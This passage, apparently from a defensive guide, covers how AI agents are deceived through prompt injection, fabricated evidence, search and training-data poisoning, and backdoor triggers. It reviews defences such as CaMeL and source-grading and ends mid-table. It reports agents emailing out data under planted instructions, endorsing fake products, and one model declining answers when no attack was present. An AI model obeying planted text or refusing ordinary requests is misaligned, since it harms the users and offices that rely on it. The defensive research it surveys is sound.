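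The row for other agents is easy to underestimate. *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) examines two protocols that many developers now use. The Model Context Protocol connects a model to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol carries requests between agents. The Agent-to-Agent protocol verifies which agent sent a request, but not why it was sent or whether it suits that agent's role. In worksheet terms, this identity check covers only the last link, so if a freight company's agent has been deceived, its messages will still pass.

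### Jones' dilemma

Jones' dilemma, one of the US deception maxims, is named after R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Ministry during the Second World War. According to the maxim, deception gets harder as the target gains more sources that could confirm the real situation. But the more of those sources the deceiver manipulates, the more likely the target is to believe the deception.

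Suppose three channels carry news of the berth, and an adversary has a one-in-ten chance of controlling each. If the chances are independent and the agent holds the shipment only when all three report a closure, the adversary succeeds one time in a thousand. With *k* channels and a chance *p* of controlling each, the adversary's chance of success is *p* to the power *k*.

The lower chance depends on the channels being independent. If the supplier's email and the top search result both repeat what the port's page says, whoever controls the page controls all three, and the chance is back to one in ten. An office should therefore count origins rather than channels, which is a good reason to trace each channel back to its sensor. Even separate origins are not fully independent, since an adversary who can break into a port's website can probably forge an email too.

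Each source the office adds to guard against false evidence also gives an adversary another place to hide an order, and prompt injection needs only one channel to succeed. If the adversary has a one-in-ten chance of controlling each of three channels, the chance of controlling at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Adding sources is clearly worthwhile only if the agent can use the facts in them without obeying any orders they contain.

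### Checking the map against AI Agent Traps

An office that fills in such a worksheet from memory will leave something out. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts adversarial content into six types by the part of the agent it acts on, so the types are a useful check on a map drawn by channel.

**Content injection** exploits the difference between the page a person sees and the data an agent reads. An instruction can be hidden in a comment in the page's code, in off-screen text, or in the pixels of an image. In one experiment that Franklin and colleagues review, instructions hidden in 280 web pages changed AI summaries in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. A website can also recognise a visiting agent and serve it a different page. An officer who opens the port's site in a browser to check on the agent may therefore see something different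 from what the agent read, so the saved copy in the worksheet's last column is important.

**Semantic manipulation** can shift a model's judgment of the same facts through confident phrasing, the order of the items or the name of the supposed author. It uses channels already on the map, but the model is itself a filter, so two notices with the same content may have different effects.

**Cognitive state traps** corrupt what an agent remembers or looks up. In one attack, the attacker used a series of crafted interactions to put malicious records into an agent's memory without direct access to it. The worksheet has a row for memory but omits the shared document folders that many agents search, where anyone who can upload a file can add text that the agent may read.

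**Behavioural control traps** are explicit commands, including commands to send private data to the adversary. Those commands reveal a gap in the worksheet, which covers only channels into the agent. Every message the agent sends to an outsider is also a channel, and the adversary may receive it.

**Systemic traps** act on many agents at once. A false closure notice might send every freight agent on the coast to the same alternative port and cause real congestion there. An adversary can also run many fake agents that appear to confirm one another, or split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over an email, a PDF and a calendar entry. An office that inspects each channel separately would pass all the pieces. Franklin and colleagues consider both this type and the last type more theoretical than the ones that act on a single agent.

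**Human-in-the-loop traps** use the agent to reach the person who supervises it. In one reported incident, hidden text caused AI summarising tools to repeat ransomware commands as if they were troubleshooting steps. The map should therefore extend beyond the agent to the officer who approves its decisions.

A false notice on the port's genuine page fits none of the six types well, because it hides nothing and its wording is neutral. The closest match is a kind of cognitive state trap in which an agent retrieves a fabricated statement from a knowledge base and treats it as fact. The list is more useful for finding channels that a defender has forgotten than for classifying ordinary lies.

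### Search results and training data

Search results and training data differ from the other channels because an adversary can plant material in them without knowing that the logistics office exists. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward to use and attract few readers. The project suggested that they were meant for the software that collects text for AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

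Whether it works is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reports a separate test of four chatbots, in which only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the network, often with a warning that the claim was disputed.

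Differences in the questions explain part of the gap. NewsGuard included leading questions and questions phrased as a propagandist might ask them, so its figure is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mainly on narrow subjects that few reliable outlets had covered. They call these subjects data voids, and think they explain the references better than successful grooming does. Chatbots that search the web can also repeat a claim that was never in their training data, so neither result shows that the network has changed a model.

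Data voids are Jones' dilemma seen from the deceiver's side. The network's sites compete with thousands of others on a famous event, but may be the only sources on an obscure one. The state of one berth in one week is a very obscure subject, so an agent that searches for it may find little besides the port's page. An adversary who adds two or three plausible sites could then supply most of the results.

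Experiments on deliberate poisoning suggest that an adversary may not need millions of articles. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that look up documents before answering. The researchers added five texts for each targeted question to a collection of millions and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. The texts only had to match the question closely enough for the system to retrieve them.

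Training data looks less safe than it once did, when people assumed that an attacker would have to corrupt a fixed share of an enormous collection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

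That poisoning made a model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Giving a model a lasting false belief, or a habit of trusting a certain website, may be harder, and today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. An adversary also has to get the documents past the developer's selection and then wait months for the result. For the supply office, search results are a more urgent worry. Training data suits a patient adversary who wants to affect many agents and doesn't need to control the exact timing.

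### Orders and reports in one stream

The worksheet lists where text can enter but not what the text can do once it arrives. Military staffs partly address this by keeping orders apart from reports. Orders come down the chain of command in set formats, and the receiver can authenticate them with codes or a challenge and reply. Reports come in by other routes, and people assess them. An intelligence officer who reads "advance at dawn" in a captured document treats it as information about the enemy's plans, not as an order to follow.

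Forged orders sometimes work on people. In October 1943, during a raid on Kassel, German-speaking British radio operators began giving false instructions to German night fighters. But a force can respond by tightening its authentication.

Counter-deception doctrine assumes that orders arrive separately from reports. This is the first of its assumptions to fail for an AI agent, because the agent's model reads both in one stream. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why the failure is hard to repair. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote it in December 2025 for security professionals who, in his experience, often mistake prompt injection for an older problem that is easier to fix.

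SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a web form asks for a supplier's name, and the program behind it pastes whatever the user types into an SQL command. An attacker can type a name followed by another command, and the database will run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank for the name and supplies the name separately, so the database treats the name as data whatever it contains. This attack, called SQL injection, was a widespread problem on the web around 2010 and is now rare.

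A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from material. Developers rely on markers and training to add that distinction. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting the security term for a program that someone tricks into using special powers they lack themselves. He advises using ordinary software to limit what the model can do and, where an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, considering not using a language model at all.

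Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan reach a similar view through military theory in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). In Boyd's OODA loop, a fighter pilot gains the advantage by completing each cycle faster than the enemy. The pilot observes through eyes and instruments, which an enemy can deceive only by physical means, such as jamming a radar. An AI agent observes by reading text, which anyone can write, so an adversary can supply its observations instead of trying to outpace it. A faster loop then leaves the agent less time to check them. The agent can't shut the adversary out, because its usefulness depends on reading the open web.

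Schneier and Raghavan also doubt the usual remedies. An attacker can include the special symbols that a developer uses to mark outside text, and can claim a high rank if the developer has trained the model to rank its instructions. They suggest that using separate models doubles the number of things to attack.

Both arguments are about how models work, and they show that the basic design comes with no guarantee. They leave open how often a well-trained model will fail and whether someone can build a guarantee around it.

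### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second, and text from tools and web pages last. They trained it to follow a lower-ranked instruction that was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if it had never seen one that conflicted with them. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some kinds absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

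Newer models resist prompt injection even better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports 949 prompt-injection tests on each of five models, with no protection beyond their own training. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

A low score can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest of the five models, scored 2.1% but completed barely a quarter of its ordinary tasks. It may have failed to carry out the attackers' instructions for the same reason it failed to carry out the users'. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks used in the test. Nobody revised those attacks to beat that model, and in large trials, adaptive attackers have broken every leading model tested.

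Training an agent to prioritise instructions from some sources over others is more like a soldier's discipline than a parameterised query. It makes the agent unlikely to obey the wrong source, but an adversary with many attempts can still look for an exception.

### Designs that fix the plan in advance

Because a model can't reliably separate orders from information, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a different approach in 2023, in which one model sees only the orders. This privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, but never sees outside text. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools.

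CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, turns the idea into a working system. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short computer program before the agent reads anything from outside. For the supply-planning agent, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
notice = fetch(port_closures_page)
closed = ask_quarantined_model("Is the berth closed this week?", notice)
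decision = "sail"
if closed:
    decision = "hold"
set_shipment(decision)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. Suppose the port's page contains a hidden instruction to send the ship to another port and tell nobody. The instruction may well fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return an answer to the question about the berth. No line in the program sends the ship elsewhere, and nothing on the page can add one. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity. CaMeL also records which sources each value came from, so an operator can write rules such as a ban on emailing private data to outsiders.

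This is close to the military arrangement, in which the order arrives by one route and reports can only supply details that the order left open. It also answers part of Schneier and Raghavan's objection about separate models, because an attacker who takes over the quarantined model gains little.

The separation can break down when several such agents work together. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a user asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages, much as a staff officer might copy an enemy leaflet into an operation order. The third agent treated the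 whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, and wrote a plan that emailed the data out.

The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source has some request that lets outside text shape a plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The instructions must not depend on anything a tool returned, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data.

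Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of that improvement came from the two older models that were easy to attack. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had little room to improve on this test, so the reason to use the design with them is its guarantee against attacks that the test did not include.

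The guarantee reduces performance. On a set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Part of the difficulty is that the planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so somebody must first document exactly what each tool returns.

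The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because it is difficult to plan clicks without seeing what is there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote long programs with a fallback for almost every step. A typical plan had 41 tool calls, compared with about five in the text-based tests for which CaMeL was designed. With larger models the system kept up to 57% of normal performance, but that figure counts a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. A single attempt at the same tasks succeeded 28% of the time. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version built on FIDES, a related Microsoft design that consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

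### Why false evidence still gets through

CaMeL's fixed plan does not stop the false closure notice, because the notice contains no instruction. The quarantined model correctly extracts the notice's contents, and the program holds the shipment, as the office designed it to. Whoever controls the port's page can therefore determine whether the shipment is held.

Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the adversary chooses among the branches of a plan that he can't rewrite. They built an advert that looked like a website's cookie-consent box. Their agent's plans routinely included a step to find and click such a box, so the agent clicked the advert and landed on a site of the attacker's choosing. They then tried two cross-checking defences. One compared the screen with the page's underlying code, which stopped the attack for some adverts but not for those whose code also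 imitated a cookie box. The other used a second model to check the first model's reading of the screen, but the second model had trouble telling fake boxes from real ones, and an image with specially altered pixels also fooled it. These results are consistent with Jones' dilemma, since a second check adds little when the adversary controls what both checks examine.

The adversary is still worse off than before. He can get the shipment held or released, since the plan provides for both, but he can't divert the ship or silence the agent. A planner can therefore leave dangerous branches out of the plan, but some branch must depend on outside facts, or the agent has no reason to read anything.

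Better reasoning won't close the gap either. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment manipulation" for content that sways an agent's decision without giving it an instruction. It writes the decision as *J*(*q*, *d*), where *q* is the user's request and *d* the untrusted data, and requires that *J* depend only on the task-relevant parts of *d*. That would rule out flattery in a product description or a hidden plea in a paper under review. But whether the berth is closed is relevant to the task, so an agent that met the requirement perfectly would still hold the shipment.

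*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Holding urgent spare parts is such an action, so under a strict reading the agent could report the closure described in the false notice but not act on it. Many offices would accept that limit for a few important decisions, but if it applied to all of them, the agent could only report what it read.

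CaMeL's record of sources offers a middle way. It shows that the value "closed" came from the port's page, so the office could forbid the agent to hold an urgent shipment on the basis of one outside source. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL can miss the influence of untrusted data when the program skips a branch. Suppose that the berth really is closed and the adversary makes the page show it as open. The program skips the line that would have changed the decision to "hold", so the decision remains "sail", and the record does not show that the adversary's page determined it. The office would have to write its rule to cover that case too. It would also have to decide which sources count as separate and how far to believe each of them, because the software cannot determine either.

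## Rating sources and their claims

CaMeL can record that the value "closed" came from the port authority's page, but the office still has to decide how much to trust that page. Intelligence services handle this by giving each report a two-character grade. Analysts do not use the grade quite as doctrine prescribes, and language models with no guidance weigh sources in ways an adversary can exploit. But software can enforce some of the rules that people find hard to follow, so the scheme may work better for AI agents than for human analysts.

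### The Admiralty system

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the system during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it. An officer rates the source of a report with a letter for reliability and its content with a number for credibility. Any letter can go with any number. The table shortens the definitions in Icard (2024), *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*.

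| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and always right so far | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources agree |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly right so far | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits the other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, fits some of the other information |
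| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, has been right before | 4 | Doubtful: possible, but there is no other information |
| E | Unreliable: a history of wrong information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The grades F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades. The letters depend on past dealings, so a new source gets an F however plausible it looks. In NATO's 2003 standard, which Dragos quotes in *STANAG 2511*, an A source is "tried and trusted".

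Under the standard, officers judge reliability and credibility independently, so a grade can show when the two differ. An A5 report comes from a source with a perfect record but contradicts everything else the officer knows, while an E1 report comes from a known liar but is confirmed by other sources. A5 is a particularly useful warning because a deceiver would like to use a source the target trusts. If officers let their trust in the source improve the credibility rating, they might grade the same report A2 and not examine it further.

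The definitions are ambiguous. Suppose the port's notice is the only information anyone has about the berth. By the table, it is a 4 (doubtful), because it is possible and nothing else bears on it. By the wording of the 2003 standard, it is a 6 (truth cannot be judged), because it offers no basis for comparison. Two careful officers could therefore rate the same notice differently.

### How analysts use the grades

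In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed 695 grades that officers from two US intelligence units had given during field exercises. According to Icard, 87% of the grades lay on the diagonal (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up 75%. Some match between letter and number is reasonable, since reliable sources are usually right. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible grades, however, and a grade given to three in four reports does little to help a commander choose between them.

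People also read the labels differently. In tests that Icard reviews, officers put the probability of something "possible" at 0.62 on average, with answers from 0.04 to 0.80. For "probable" the average was lower, at 0.51, with answers from 0.10 to 0.99. In 1975, US Army captains compared pairs of graded reports and separately gave each grade a probability. In about a third of cases, their two sets of answers conflicted or left the order unclear.

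In 2023, Irwin, Mandel and colleagues reported that analysts who judged the same grade twice were less consistent when its letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. That finding may come from the study's method of scoring errors. It did not recur in a later experiment with 74 Canadian and British analysts, which used a different measure, and it largely disappeared from the 2023 data under that measure too.

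The 74 analysts rated E1 information as more likely than A5 information to be accurate, but rated A5 information as more trustworthy. Because the ranking depended on the question, an office that asks a model to grade reports should always use the same question, preferably how likely the claim is to be true.

Irwin and Mandel have suggested giving analysts a standard list of questions and combining several people's ratings. Both are easy to do with software, as is judging the source and the claim separately. An officer who knows who sent a report can't forget it while weighing the content, but a program can remove the source's name before passing the claim to a model.

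### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 openly available models choose between conflicting sources. They used fictional people, buildings and products, so that no model could know the answer from its training. Each model saw two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to pick an answer. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the choice moved. For source *x* on the first table and source *y* on the second, the preference for *x* is

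*P*(first answer, with *x* and *y* named) − *P*(first answer, with no sources named).

The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. That ranking is defensible, but all 13 models preferred the social media user's table to the government's when the user's table appeared twice under the same username. Repeating the table moved the average preference by 30 percentage points. Showing a table from each of two different users moved it by 34 points, but naming two users above a single table moved it by only 6. The models responded much more to the amount of text than to the number of people behind it.

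Instructing the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training of one small model, combined with an instruction about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. All the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so an agent that reasons first may do better.

Models also favour particular real outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events. For each event, the models were asked to choose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping only the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the bias worse.

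Preferring a known outlet is sensible for a reader who can't check the facts, and some of the models' preferences varied sensibly by subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. But the outlet's name affects how a model treats the content, which the Admiralty rule forbids. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes similar credibility priors in models that read images, though for only eight outlets, and warns that an adversary could exploit them to make a false claim seem credible or to suppress a true one.

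Khan and colleagues found that models generally treat a brand, its web address and its social media handle alike if they look similar. One small model preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its real handle, @apfactcheck. A model that judges a source by how its name looks can fail to recognize a real source or accept an imitation.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, separated trust in a speaker from the effect of what the speaker said. They used Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the wolves among them. Forty configurations of open models read 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another, and reported on a seven-point scale how each message changed their view of both players. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused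 rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf.

The models couldn't see anyone's role, and a wolf's accusation may have read just like a villager's, so those two figures may be less damning than they look. It is harder to excuse that, on average, models also became less suspicious of the accuser, even when the accuser was a wolf, so that an unconfirmed claim improved its own source's standing. The largest models, those with 30 billion parameters or more, resisted accusations from players they already distrusted, so a model can make some use of well-founded distrust of a source.

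### Claims that arrive as tool results

An agent may write an unchecked guess in its notes and get it back from a tool days later with a record number and a date. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested whether that presentation matters. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain, and Bronder planted a wrong code in the earlier messages.

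The model never adopted the code when it appeared in a statement attributed to the assistant itself. When the code appeared in a tool result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. A further test showed that the tool format was not necessary. Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and varied which of them held the wrong code. The model adopted the wrong code from ordinary text in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool result in 57 of 60. It may be enough for a prompt to present something as a record the model should use.

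The experiment tested one model on one artificial task, and the planted record was the only information about the item. In one version, extra fields in the tool result marked the claim as unchecked. The model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was right, it used the code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. The warning made the model more hesitant but no better at telling right records from wrong ones. In a separate run, the model could look up the correct code with a tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and gave the right answer every time.

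### Manufactured agreement

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often web content planted by an adversary leads agents to endorse a product or service. They put 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology to agents built on 13 models, and replaced one to three of the top search results with fabricated ones. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended what the adversary was promoting.

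| What the adversary planted | Average success over 13 models |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| A false statement hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| A misleading excerpt in the search results | 1.2% |
| One fake institutional source | 14.2% |
| Three fake sources that agree | 24.8% |
| A fake authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

These agents almost never obeyed a hidden instruction, but they were much easier to mislead with false evidence. The most effective method was a chain of citations in which three results led back to one fabricated claim. This is the weakness behind Jones' dilemma, since sources confirm a claim only if they have separate origins.

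On Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three in the version without citations. Showing the same fake institution two or three times made little difference, which seems to conflict with the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that their models had to choose an answer immediately, while a search agent reads up to ten results and writes a recommendation. The adversary therefore has to invent some extra names, which takes very little effort.

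The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash to 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The low rates may not carry over to a shipping office. GPT-5.4-mini made few searches, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied on what it already knew. In a second test, they asked for add-ons for agent software and planted three sources recommending a nonexistent one. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it and gave the install command in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all ten, but it also failed to give a useful answer in ten cases with no attack. No model already knows whether a berth is open this week, so the second test is probably the better guide for a shipping office.

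A prompt telling agents to scrutinise and cross-check sources lowered the attack success rate on all three models that received it, from 17.4% to 6.1% in the best case and from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers conclude that agents need software that tracks provenance and tests whether sources are independent, with prompts as a supplement.

### Reliability and its surface signs

Language models can match experts' ratings of news outlets fairly well. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the home pages of 2,286 outlets and compared their ratings with those of the rating company NewsGuard. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the outlets it rated unreliable. They did worse on the outlets it rated reliable. The harshest model rated 35% of these unreliable, and the models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets.

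The models did this with surprisingly little information. Given only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) of 0.78. Adding the home page raised it to 0.86. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Much of the apparent assessment may therefore be recall of an outlet's reputation. When the models listed reasons, they associated reliability with phrases such as "local news" and unreliability with the names of politicians. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models apply patterns from training rather than explicit standards.

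Recall is a reasonable way to assign a letter, because a source's reputation is a secondhand account of its track record. People don't necessarily do better. In the same study, non-experts who followed a set procedure showed little or no agreement with NewsGuard. But recall fails for a source that was not in the training data, such as a small freight company, and surface signs fail when an adversary copies them. The forged institutions in Chen's experiment had official-looking addresses and academic formatting for that purpose. In these cases, a model is safer if it declines to rate the source. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information, which amounts to giving it an F.

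### What signed provenance can prove

Software can check a message's source much more reliably than a model can. The usual tool is a digital signature, a number that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

Several standards use signatures. A website's certificate lets the agent's software confirm that it has connected to the domain it asked for. In email, DKIM lets the sender's domain sign messages, and DMARC lets the receiver check that the domain matches the visible sender. C2PA, developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed history to an image, video or document, with details such as which camera or program produced the file and how it was later edited.

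None of these proves that a message is true. If someone breaks into the port's web server and edits the closure notice, the certificate check still passes, because the page still comes from the port's domain. A signature on each notice would help only if the port kept its signing key on another machine. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the sender is who the office thinks it is, because an adversary can register a domain one letter away from the supplier's and sign every email correctly. An old notice's signature stays valid too, so the office needs to check that the signed text includes the berth and the dates.

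A missing signature proves even less, because most honest web pages have no signed notices, many websites remove C2PA data from uploaded images, and ships broadcast their positions unsigned. Signatures are best at ruling out easy impersonation, which lets the office match a message to the right entry in its records.

### Grading the port's notice

A rating procedure for the supply-planning agent can divide the work according to what each part does well. Ordinary software checks provenance. It then takes the letter from a record that the office maintains, without using the model's impression of the source. The model judges only the claim against the other evidence, with the sources' names removed. In the invented case, the software might produce this:

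| Report | Provenance | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Port's page: the berth is closed until Tuesday | The port's usual domain | B: right in 198 of 200 weekly checks |
| Email in the supplier's name: the berth is under repair | Valid signature from a domain the office has never dealt with | F |
| Position feed: another ship is unloading at the berth | The usual provider, but unsigned ship broadcasts | B: right in 190 of 200 checks |

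The page and the feed contradict each other, so each claim is a 5 for now. The email agrees with the page, but its sender is unknown and may have copied the notice or forged both, so the office needs an independent source. An officer telephones the terminal, using a number already on file, and learns that the cranes are working. The feed's report becomes a B1 and the closure notice stays a B5. The B5 means that a normally good source has published something false, and the staff should find out why.

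Probability theory shows why a good letter isn't enough. Suppose the berth closes in 2% of weeks, and the page reports 95% of real closures but also reports a closure by mistake in 1% of the other weeks. The odds that a reported closure is real are

(0.02 × 0.95) : (0.98 × 0.01), or about 1.9 to 1,

which is a probability of 66%. The page is right about 99% of the time, yet a third of its closure notices are wrong, because closures are rare. Now suppose that a ship appears to be unloading in 60% of checks when the berth is open, and in 5% when it is closed because the feed has made an error. Seeing one there divides the odds by 12 and lowers the probability of a closure to 14%. Comparing rival explanations in this way is also the basis of analysis of competing hypotheses.

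Software can apply the grade, for example by refusing to hold an urgent shipment unless the closure is graded 1. The office should not rely on pasting "B5" into the agent's prompt, because Bronder's warning label had little useful effect and a model may rate a message untrustworthy and still follow its instructions.

### Sources without a past

Using the letter means assuming that a source has a track record that predicts its next report. The port's 1% error rate comes from weeks when nobody was trying to deceive the office. A long clean record is therefore poor protection against deception, even though it is good protection against carelessness. That is another reason to keep the number separate from the letter.

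Someone also has to find out which reports were right. If the agent holds every shipment when a closure notice appears and nobody checks the berth afterwards, the office may record a false notice as correct. Regularly checking a few routine notices would make the record more reliable than counting only the reports that caused trouble.

The system also assumes that identities are hard to fake. A human source may take years to establish, and one who earns an E can't easily return under another identity. An adversary whose web domain earns an E can abandon it and buy another for a few dollars, and the new one starts with an F. For risky actions, the office should therefore treat an F no better than an E. This is hard on honest newcomers, so a new supplier would need another way to earn trust, such as an introduction through a contract officer who has met its staff.

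Finally, the rater has to remember past dealings with sources. An agent that starts each task afresh knows only the reputations it learned in training, which cover famous newspapers but not the port's web page. Keeping a record outside the model solves this and lets every agent in the office use it. The agent shouldn't be able to write to this record, because an adversary could then manipulate it into promoting his own sources. For example, the agent might copy an email's claim that its sender is a trusted partner into the record, where it could later be used as evidence for a B rating.

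## Detecting deception in the evidence

A source's track record shows how often it makes honest mistakes, but catching a deliberate lie requires treating deception as one possible explanation of the evidence and looking for facts that would distinguish it from the honest one. Armed forces and intelligence services have procedures for this, and software can carry out many of the steps. But in controlled tests, people who use the best-known method choose the right answer about as often as people who don't, and neither people nor language models are very good at spotting a lie by reading it.

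### The Army's procedure

The U.S. Army sets out its procedure for detecting deception in a two-page appendix to FM 3-13.4. Before any suspicious report arrives, intelligence staff and the officers who plan the Army's own deceptions study how the enemy has deceived people in the past, what it can fake, what it is trying to achieve and how its forces normally behave. They then compare what they see with that normal behaviour.

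For the comparison they can borrow five terms from operations security, where staff use them to find out what their own unit gives away. The terms suit the port's closure notice well:

- **Signature:** the features that make something recognisable, such as the layout and reference number of the port's notices.
- **Association:** what normally goes with it. A real closure brings a repair contractor, a message to harbour pilots and ships moving to other berths.
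- **Profile:** the whole pattern, for example that this port announces repairs two weeks ahead.
- **Contrast:** a departure from the profile, such as a closure that the port announces on the day.
- **Exposure:** when a sign is visible and for how long. A notice that appears an hour before the agent's daily check and vanishes the next morning deserves a second look.

The Army counts an analyst's sense that "something is amiss" as a possible indicator of deception. Someone who has read the port's notices for years may have that sense without being able to explain it. An agent that starts each task afresh can't develop that sense because it has no profile to compare the notice with, so the office has to store old notices and tell the agent what is normal.

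Staff may also notice a contrast but explain it away because it conflicts with what they believe. The Army therefore wants planners to give tactical indicators more weight than strategic assumptions in some phases of an operation. In the port case, one ship leaving a supposedly closed berth should count for more than a general belief that the port authority is reliable.

Once deception is suspected, a working group tries to reconstruct the enemy's plan. The group can include deception planners, intelligence analysts, operations planners and a red team, whose members play the enemy. They work through "see, think, do" from the enemy's side and write down the likely goal, target, story, channels and expected feedback. Then they direct intelligence collection at evidence that would confirm the plan or rule it out. In the port example, they would expect a second message backing up the notice,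 and perhaps somebody watching the ship's position. This step is the most worth copying because it turns a vague suspicion into questions that can be answered. How to respond to a confirmed deception is a separate decision.

### Four checklists

Analysts need prompting to consider deception at all, because people fit awkward facts into the picture they already have. Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, makes this point in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, where he argues that the deceiver has a clear advantage and that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* also begins with mindset and the difficulty of judging adversaries who conceal their intentions.

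Analysts' training material turns the problem into four checklists, usually known by their acronyms.

| Checklist | What it asks | The port's notice |
|---|---|---|
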